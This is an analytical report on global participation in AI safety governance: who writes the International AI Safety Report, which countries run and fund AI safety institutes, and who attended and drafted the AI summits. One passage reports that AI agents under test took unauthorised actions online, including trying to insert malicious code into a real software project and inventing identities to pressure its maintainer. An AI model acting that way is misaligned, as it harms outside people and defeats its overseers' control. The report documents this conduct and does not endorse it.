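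The report lists another 71 people as "informal reviewers" without giving their employers. The 2024 rules call for openness about contributors' interests, but readers have to look up each of these reviewers themselves.

### Three editions compared

The report has had three versions, and the share of writers from outside the West has fallen with each new version. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was the interim edition of May 2024. The writer totals for 2024 and 2025 include the scientific lead, Mindermann.

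| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| At US institutions | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| At UK institutions | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Elsewhere | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Nominating countries | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Outside organisations commenting | 5 | 33 | 48 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 12 | 20 |

Writers from elsewhere made up 12% of the team in 2024, 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. These percentages represent only one or two people, so a single appointment would change them noticeably. The share of senior advisers from elsewhere fell from 27% to 22% and then 17%, a drop that involves more people and is harder to dismiss. It depends slightly on how Pascale Fung is classified, because she left the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology for Meta. The table counts her under Hong Kong in 2024 and 2025, and moving her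 would reduce the 2025 count to six.

The effective number of countries among the writers moved in the other direction, from 2.6 to 2.9 to 3.5. It rose because the American share fell from 59% to 33% while the British share rose from 6% to 33%. The measure depends on the size of each country's share, not on which country holds it, so a 33% share counts the same whether it is British or Brazilian.

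Much of the change came from turnover. Only 13 of the 30 people who wrote the 2025 edition returned as writers in 2026. Those who left include Leila Khalatbari, who was at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Chinasa Okolo, who co-wrote *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. Okolo worked at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, so this departure isn't counted as a loss of a writer from elsewhere, even though the team lost someone who studies the Global Majority's place in AI governance.

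The outside organisations that review the report have become more numerous and more international, while its writers have become less international. In 2024 the secretariat thanked five organisations for their comments. All were based in Britain, and one was the government institute that hosted the secretariat. By 2026 there were 48, with 42% based outside Britain. OpenAI joined the reviewers that year, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer that had reviewed the 2025 edition, was no longer among them.

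### The secretariat

Fourteen people run the process day to day. Nine work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. A year earlier, eight were at the UK institute and two at Mila.

The secretariat does some clerical work, but under the rules it also advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text useful to policymakers. It collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Because it summarises the objections of 32 people for the Chair, it has some influence over which ones get attention.

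The British government also commissioned the report, holds the copyright and publishes it in a departmental research series. British institutions and the British government supply 25 people in total across the writers, senior advisers, panel members and secretariat, and American ones supply 20.

The UK government states on its page introducing the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Taken literally, this can't be quite right, because the government also explains there that the writers considered comments from industry and included them where needed. It would be more defensible to say that no company or government could insist on a change. Bengio has written that Britain's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was important to him, and the rules do leave every final decision to the Chair.

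The British government agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries found a long-term international home for the report. According to IISD, the secretariat was still inside the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026.

### Speed, independence and ownership

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest discussion of this arrangement. The paper was published in August 2024, following a workshop held by Carnegie and the University of Oxford. It lists the report's weaknesses frankly, although three of the people who wrote it were, or later became, involved in the report. Claire Dennis later worked in the report's secretariat, Kwan Yee Ng was already one of its writers, and Scott Singer became one for the 2026 edition.

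The main argument for keeping the report led by scientists is that AI changes fast, so a report that took five years would describe systems no longer in use. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes the project as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But representatives of 195 governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Bengio's team produced its interim report six months after the Bletchley summit, followed by two full editions and two updates in less than two years.

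Their second argument is that the report needs specialist writers, because much of the important research on advanced AI is never peer reviewed and the writers have to judge for themselves which sources to trust. These specialists need enough freedom to follow the evidence, including into forecasts and scenarios.

Independence from governments matters most for those uncertain questions. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The same problem could arise if governments had to approve a passage on losing control of AI systems line by line, particularly if they hoped to attract the companies building those systems.

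Pouget and colleagues point out that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them high-income. The panel lists confirm this, since the World Bank classes 19 of the original 30 countries as high-income. They also object that Britain set the procedures on its own and gave the Chair full editorial control. The British government says the Chair and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts would be accurate if the government drafted the rules and the panel accepted them afterwards.

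Governments that had no part in a report may also feel free to ignore it. Pouget and colleagues think that scientific rigour alone won't persuade them and that the process of reaching agreement has political value in itself. A narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI could put off countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits.

They concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once, and recommended two. An independent team would continue the annual report on advanced AI, while the United Nations would run a slower, broader process in which member states helped write the findings. The UN Panel has a broad remit, as they recommended, but governments do not help write its report.

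None of the three new hosts they considered for the independent report has taken it over either. They rated the network of AI safety institutes weak on global inclusion. The OECD had a strong record of producing technical reports but a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, scored well on independence and inclusion, but its funding was less secure.

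The case for letting scientists control the report is stronger than the case for the present choice of scientists. To be fast and independent, the report needs a small writing team that no government can overrule, but it doesn't need two-thirds of that team to work in the United States and Britain. Bengio could appoint writers in São Paulo, Nairobi or Bangalore without giving Brazil, Kenya or India a veto, and Pouget and colleagues themselves wanted the independent report to continue "with greater global inclusion".

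The writers may come from few countries because specialists in advanced AI are concentrated in a few places and a team working to tight deadlines recruits people it already knows. This explanation is partly convincing for the technical chapters, where the relevant experiments often come from a handful of laboratories. It is less convincing for the chapters on labour markets and on how societies can prepare for AI, which depend more on local conditions. The senior advisers in Brazil and Chile and the reviewing organisations in Kenya, Rwanda and India also show that the team already knows qualified people in some of the places where it has no writers.

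## Which countries have AI safety institutes, and who staffs and funds them?

Some of the evidence that expert panels review comes from AI safety institutes. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the institutes' international network, and Kenya is the only one of the nine that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income.

### Members of the network

The network began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published in July 2026, lists the same ten members.

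The network's membership has changed less than the names of the network and the British institute. According to the UK Government, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, where Britain also took over as coordinator. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in February 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said that "Security" in the British institute's new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

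The American institute changed more. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. MeriTalk reported that the institute's consortium of outside organisations also lost "Safety" from its name in May 2026 and now promotes American AI as part of its work. The United States left the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report but has stayed in the network.

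*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, July 2026), a paper on independent checks of AI systems, lists two members of the network from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore. It counts eleven members in total, one more than the official lists. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called his country the only member from the Global South. Both can be right, because only some lists put Singapore in the Global South. No member is from Latin America.

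China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, are also outside. Both have comparable bodies, though each is closer to a federation of existing groups than to the British model of a single government laboratory. India's government announced an institute in January 2025 as a hub linking existing universities and research centres, and Wählisch includes India among the countries with institutes. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, an alliance of research institutions launched in February 2025.

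Germany will probably be the next rich European country to join the network of AI safety institutes. At the Seoul summit in 2024 it promised to support such institutes, but its National Security Council only decided to create one on 8 June 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) reports that joint statements with Britain and France point towards membership.

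Exclusion may not be the only reason Africa has only one member. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined the AI strategies of 13 African countries and found that all heavily stressed economic development. It rated attention to safety as low in six and high in only two, Nigeria and Morocco. A government short of money for clinics may reasonably decide not to fund a laboratory to test American chatbots. But neither Nigeria nor Morocco is in the network, so a government's interest in safety is not enough to bring membership.

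### Money and staff

Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the institutes' average budget at $10 million and their staff at "a few dozen people", but cite no source for either figure. The British institute is much larger. In October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had more than a hundred technical experts, a figure that excludes administrators. Later that month, HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the institute would receive an additional £120 million.

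The British institute also supports research elsewhere through the Alignment Project, a group of funders distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Canada's institute launched in November 2024, the Canadian government gave it C$50 million over five years.

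| Institute | Money | Staff | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £120 million on top of existing funding | More than 100 technical experts | October 2026 |
| United Kingdom, with other funders | Up to £27 million in research grants | – | March 2026 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | – | November 2024 |
| Germany | Long-term arrangements unsettled | Initial core drawn from two federal agencies | August 2026 |
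| Average of all members, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard | $10 million | A few dozen | July 2026 |

These figures measure different things, so they can't simply be added up, but they allow a rough test of the $10 million average. At that average, eleven institutes would have $110 million a year in total. HM Treasury gave the new British money as a total, which is $156 million at $1.30 to the pound. If it lasts four years, it adds $39 million a year to whatever the institute already received. For the $10 million average to hold, the other ten institutes could average no more than about $7 million a year, which is close to Canada's C$10 million.

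The $10 million figure could be about right as an average and still describe few of the members, because it is far too low for Britain and may be too high for several others. A small institute can contribute to shared guidance but would struggle to run a large programme of experiments, so better-funded members have more influence over the network's knowledge. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposed joint funding so that members with fewer resources could take part in working groups.

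Even a well-funded institute depends on its government. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's new government had disbanded the science and technology department that housed the AI Security Institute, prompting a member of the House of Lords to ask whether the institute could keep up its momentum. The extra £120 million came afterwards, so the reorganisation didn't lead to a cut. Wählisch recommends stable funding and freedom to publish inconvenient findings to protect institutes from a change of government.

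### Where senior staff come from

The careers of a few British leaders are public, and they span AI companies, policy research, intelligence and political advice. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer until September 2026, had worked at OpenAI and before that at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2024 to lead research, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, interim director in late 2025, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, had advised an earlier prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI.

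Four people are too few to show the mix of backgrounds among more than a hundred staff. Between September and November 2026, official notices named three people in senior posts: the two directors and Leung, who became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). To find out what share of the staff once worked for AI companies, a researcher would have to trace the rest through research papers and personal websites, and would probably miss those who came from the intelligence services.

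The institute needs skills that few people have. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. Germany has begun by using staff at its cybersecurity agency and its network regulator. Institutes can also find scarce skills through secondment, in which someone works temporarily for another body while keeping their original job. This causes little difficulty between two public agencies, but someone seconded from an AI developer may be testing the products of a company they expect to return to.

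### Access depends on the developers

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, since no law requires companies to provide it. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

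Wählisch writes that an institute that criticises a developer too strongly could lose access to the developer's next model, while the developer can mention government testing in its own publications without disclosing what the testers found or whether it fixed the problem. The institute can't order a company to improve its safeguards or delay a release. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in the House of Commons that testing before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach.

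This dependence could influence which risks an institute studies, though there is little direct evidence that it has. Developers have good reason to welcome help finding a flaw that criminals might exploit, but less reason to welcome a study of whether a poor country relies too heavily on their products.

### What the institutes test and what they don't

Much of the British institute's published work concerns what AI models can do. It includes tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and research on whether models could evade human control. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are more concerned with what happens when a government or company uses AI to make decisions about people.

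Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments from the past decade. They argue that no safety institute is responsible for examining systems that allocate welfare, control access to health care or help farmers get credit.

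One example is a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. Each month it suggests alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. Its designers wanted to predict violations of children's rights, but they trained it to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, because it could predict that outcome best. The system was therefore likely to miss children whom the authorities had already overlooked.

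The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks high-risk cases above low-risk ones, where 1 is perfect. But only about three children in 1,000 were separated from their families, and most of the others were easy to rank correctly. At the threshold for alerts, the system missed 27% of the children who were later separated. If it flagged 5% of all 3.9 million children, or 195,000, only about 8,500 of those flagged, or one in 23, would be among those separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of the training data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the bodies that commissioned it never published it.

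A second, published audit covered Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 68% of men and 39% of women. A test of a model's ability to write malware would not reveal either problem.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a stake in this argument. Galdon Clavell heads a professional association of algorithm auditors, and Eticas, the group that published the paper, carried out both audits. They also wrongly describe the International AI Safety Report as the network's first report, although its interim edition appeared six months before the network existed. Their count is still useful because they list the cases behind it and explain which ones they exclude.

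Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the institutes slightly too narrowly. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems, not just models, in realistic conditions, which is close to what they want. In Germany, the new institute's remit is still in dispute. According to Wählisch, the digital industry association Bitkom wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover employment, health care, public services and law enforcement.

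### Do rare skills justify the gap?

The usual reply is that only a few institutes can test frontier models, so those few should concentrate on that. The work requires specialists whom technology companies also want to hire, and developers are unlikely to share unreleased models with dozens of governments. Testing can also be dangerous. Wählisch writes that in July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. If an institute with more than a hundred experts can lose control of a test, there is a case against thirty small institutes running similar tests.

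The point about access is weaker than it used to be. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so an institute in Nairobi or Brasília can test these models without anyone's permission if it has the computers and staff. The British institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

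A shortage of skilled people also doesn't explain why so few check AI systems already in use. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas carried out thirteen short assessments of AI projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with the German development agency GIZ. The assessments were less thorough than full audits, but Eticas found practical problems in every project. For a system that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, its advice included balancing the number of men and women in the data and removing farmers' names before publishing it. Such checks take knowledge of statistics and of the place, which is easier to find than experience with unreleased models.

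Britain's institute doesn't audit British welfare algorithms either, but other British organisations can examine AI systems. They include 524 companies that sell checks, tools or advice, according to a government study that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite. Most poorer countries have far fewer such organisations. The gap is therefore due more to this shortage than to any fault of the institutes, and adding more countries to the network wouldn't close it unless someone also paid for audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to require an independent evaluation of the AI systems they fund.

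Auditors also struggle to get access to these systems. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases, but it was refused access and had to publish its method and human rights findings instead.

### A network for the Global South

Some organisations in poorer countries have formed their own network rather than wait for government institutes. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. These are research and civil society groups, whereas governments run the network of AI safety institutes.

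Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own institutes soon. Local organisations could meanwhile test AI in the places where people use it and press for those findings to reach international bodies. The network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of how well models work in several languages
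- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on labour markets
- an evaluation of AI tools that give health information

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why language matters. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that misunderstands the phrase could miss an emergency, and an engineer in London is unlikely to think of testing for that.

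Digital Watch's summary of the network's launch mentions no core funder. Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and shared data, and an official from the Indian government's AI programme gave political support. If Microsoft's help became a large part of the budget, the network would face a version of the British institute's problem, since it would depend on a company whose products it might need to criticise.

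Several similar networks were starting at the same time, including in Africa and China, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre urged them to coordinate. The project on government purchasing may be the most useful of the five for auditors, because a ministry buying an AI system can make independent access a condition of the contract, which is much easier than asking for it afterwards.

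## Who was invited to the AI summits?

Twenty-eight governments took part in the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 118 countries took part in the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, where research groups from poorer countries also launched their own network for testing AI. These totals don't show which delegates only listened, which spoke or chaired a session, and which had helped write the declaration before the summit opened.

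### Four summits compared

The UK government listed the participating governments and organisations for the Bletchley summit in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and for the Seoul summit in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France and India appear to have published no comparable list of organisations. No host seems to have published its invitations, so the table shows who came, or had confirmed that they would, but not who declined.

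| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 28 | 20 | More than 100 | About 118 |
| Countries that signed | 28 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 89 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 | No list | No list |
| Universities | 17 | 2 | No list | No list |
| Other research and civil society bodies | 29 | 7 | No list | No list |
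| Who invited them | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-chair | India |

The signature totals leave out the European Union and international organisations. The Paris participation figure counts the countries participants came from, some of which may not have sent a government delegation. The university totals count each list entry separately, so Oxford accounts for three of the 17 entries at Bletchley and Stanford for two.

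The same number of countries attended the Bletchley summit as signed its declaration, but the two lists differ. Chile is listed as a signatory in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) but is not on the list of attendees. New Zealand is on the list of attendees but joined the declaration only in October 2024.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement on the second. Eight of those 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, are missing from the published list of participants. China is on that list but signed neither text. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington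 think tank, compares Bletchley's 29 signatories with 11 for Seoul, counting the EU both times. This comparison makes Seoul look much smaller than Bletchley because it leaves out the ministers' statement, which had 28 signatories.

The United Kingdom and the United States, two of the most important participants in the Paris summit, refused to sign its statement. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) also does not list four other countries that had signed at Bletchley (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) as signatories. It lists 58 countries, the EU and the African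 Union Commission, for a total of 60, one fewer than CSIS reported.

Most of the growth in signatory countries between Bletchley and Paris came from Europe. All 27 EU members signed in Paris, compared with six at Bletchley, and Europe's share of the countries rose from about a third to more than half. The number of African countries rose from three to seven, but their share rose only from 11% to 12%.

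The United States and Britain returned as signatories at New Delhi, and China and Russia signed too. India's technology minister first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the number of countries to 89. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) wrongly counts the two organisations, apparently the EU and a UN agricultural fund, as nations. The Millennium Post's *AI for All* reports that 118 countries participated. If that figure is right, about a quarter of them didn't sign.

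### The guest list at Bletchley

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped to organise the first summit for the British prime minister, said in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) that he wanted it small because Bletchley Park has little space and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. He planned a rough balance between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. Tech Monitor quoted him as saying that the companies invited should be those building the most powerful models, because the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk".

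The final list was looser than that. Besides the British hosts, it includes 27 governments, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 industry organisations, 120 in all. The industry group includes a trade association, a defence company and an investment group, none of which was training a frontier model. The table below groups the 86 non-governmental organisations by headquarters country.

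| Headquarters | Academic and civil society | Industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Other Europe | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Canada | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rest of the world | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Not placed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **46** | **40** | **86** |

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 American industry bodies, one fewer. The difference probably comes from a borderline case such as Hugging Face, which has roots in both New York and Paris.

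Three-quarters of the organisations came from the United States or Britain. Among the 85 whose country is known, the effective number of countries is 3.1, close to the 3.5 for the writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. For governments it is 28, because each had one place. The governments of Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya all attended Bletchley, but the list included no company, university or charity based in those countries. Africa had two organisations, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Nigerian company Rise Networks. Latin America had one, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

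These figures count organisations, because the list doesn't name individuals, so a company that sent four people counts the same as a charity that sent one. In January 2024 ministers were still promising a more detailed list, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

In Seoul six months later, the organisers kept the same invitation list, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, but the published list was much shorter and had a different national balance. The number of British organisations fell from 22 to one, or two if Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google, while the number of South Korean ones rose from two to six. No organisation from Africa or Latin America remained. Industry's share of the non-governmental places rose from just under half to two-thirds. This slightly overstates the change, because the 18 industry names include the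 Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which Britain had listed under academia and civil society for Bletchley.

### The open letter

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, in an open letter that the summit was a "missed opportunity". Connected by Data, a British campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and union confederations representing tens of millions of workers.

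Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the signatories objected to both the guest list and the agenda. They wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised", and that the event focused on remote existential risks from systems whose makers were helping to shape the rules. They wanted more attention to existing harms, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled for a loan.

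Emran Mian, the civil servant responsible for digital technology, answered this criticism in evidence to MPs a week after the summit (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said people had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones, and pointed to the published list. Clifford added that one session had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the user was working class.

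Mian had a point about the range of views. The list includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for work on present harms, and AI Now had also signed the letter, as had Mozilla. But the list includes no trade unions. His reply therefore answers the complaint about existential risk better than the one about workers, whom the TUC had said the organisers left out.

### Chairs, speakers and closed sessions

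Some meetings at Bletchley were open only to selected participants. All the participating governments, including China, could join the discussions on the first day. On the second day, China attended a session where ministers agreed to commission what became the International AI Safety Report, but not a parallel session that Sunak chaired, which Clifford called "like-mindeds-only". Sunak's session included the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, and had a separate invitation list for companies.

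Nine developers were on that list. Seven were American companies that had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the other two were Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral. All nine agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The other industry bodies at Bletchley and two-thirds of the governments there took no part in this agreement.

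Clifford denied that the separate session reflected a disagreement with China. He said governments with long-standing security cooperation needed to discuss intrusive tests with companies operating in their own jurisdictions, and that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. The second reason has weakened since 2023 because people outside China can now download some of the strongest Chinese models.

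For international work on AI safety science, membership of the closed session mattered more than the number of countries at the summit. The ten countries in that session were the same ten whose leaders signed the Seoul declaration six months later. An annex to the declaration set out their ambition for an international network on the science of AI safety. Eight of the nine countries now in the network of AI safety institutes are among those ten, and the other is Kenya.

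Chairing was also more concentrated than attendance. The first day at Bletchley had eight roundtables, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) names the person who led each:

- François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, on misuse
- Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on unpredictable advances
- Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, on loss of control
- Marietje Schaake of Stanford on risks to society
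- Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, on what developers should do
- Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI on national policy
- Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment on international policy
- Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser, on research

Of the eight session chairs, three worked at American institutions, two at British ones, and one each at Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean ones. None worked in Africa, Latin America or India, and none worked for a company. A count by nationality would differ slightly, since Schaake is Dutch. The chairs had some influence over the public record, because Britain discussed each session's summary with its chair before publishing it.

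South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak, the two hosts, jointly led the leaders' session in Seoul, according to the UK government's published programme.

More people from poorer countries spoke in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*, a record of one part of the leaders' session, lists speakers from Egypt, Kenya, Uganda and Zimbabwe, as well as from Belgium, Portugal, Singapore and the International Labour Organization, which was represented by its head. A speech lets a government put its concerns on record before other leaders, but it comes too late to change much in a declaration that officials have already negotiated.

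### Who prepared the declarations

Diplomats do most of the work on a summit declaration before the delegates arrive. For example, EU member states approved their endorsement of the Paris statement on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025).

A much smaller group prepared the Paris summit than attended it. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, and contact groups in which more than 800 people took part from the summer of 2024. Australia had a seat, and its government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* says the steering committee and working groups "led the summit outcomes". The governance working group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology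 companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.

The preparatory groups for the Paris summit included 29 states, about as many as the 28 that attended the first summit at Bletchley, even though attendance more than tripled between the two summits. The groups' purpose was broader than drafting, so fewer than 29 states may have worked on the final wording.

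Some participants also thought attending had brought little influence. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, reported in *AI Action Summit* that the African Union was prominent in Paris but Latin America was largely absent. Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica attended, but TEDIC judged that they had minimal effect on the agenda.

India opened the preparations to many more countries through seven working groups, on subjects such as skills, science, energy and access to AI resources. Eight days before the summit officially opened on 16 February, India's Press Information Bureau (2026) announced that more than 100 countries were "engaging" through these groups. India chaired each group alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good* names Debjani Ghosh of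 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, as the Indian co-chair of the economic growth group.

Foreign co-chairs gave other governments a formal role, but only the host country had a chair in all seven groups. "Engaging" is also vague, since it could describe both a country that wrote part of a group's report and one whose embassy joined a single video call.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft of the declaration that officials sent to EU member states on 10 February. The number of participating countries was still blank, and the list of endorsing countries read "A", "B" and "C". The rest was largely in place, including the opening principle of welfare and happiness for all, a charter on spreading access to AI, and a shared collection of safety tools called the Trusted AI Commons. Less than two weeks later, Indian newspapers reported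 all three as results of the summit.

At least 27 governments besides India therefore had a chance to read and comment on the text beforehand. The draft doesn't identify who wrote it, which governments had asked for the revisions, or whether countries outside the EU had received it at the same time. New Delhi clearly had wider attendance and consultation than Bletchley, but the figure of 118 countries doesn't show whether its drafting group was also wider, which remains unknown.

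### Meetings outside the summit series

The UN Advisory Body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the texts from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 68 others took part in at least one but not all.

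The count measures formal participation and weights each initiative equally, so signing a two-page statement counts as much as spending two years negotiating a treaty. The choice of initiatives also affects the result. Because one is a G7 statement, only G7 members could take part in all seven initiatives. Leaving out UN and regional work makes some countries look less active than they are. For example, an African government's help in preparing the African Union's AI strategy is not counted.

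The figure of 118 depends less on the G7, since being in any one of the seven initiatives kept a country out of the count. It does depend on the date, because Bhutan, Nepal and Tanzania were in none of the seven but have since signed the New Delhi declaration. Adding that declaration would lower the total.

All 193 member states could attend the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. In *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening discussion, El Salvador's representative called it a "truly universal" space. That describes the right to attend, whereas the figures for Bletchley (28) and New Delhi (118) count countries that took part, so 193 is not a comparable attendance figure.

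When France hosted the G7 in Évian-les-Bains in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral, along with several AI startups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes this as unprecedented. The leaders and executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure over a working lunch.

At the New Delhi summit, governments endorsed the declaration, while Indian and foreign companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

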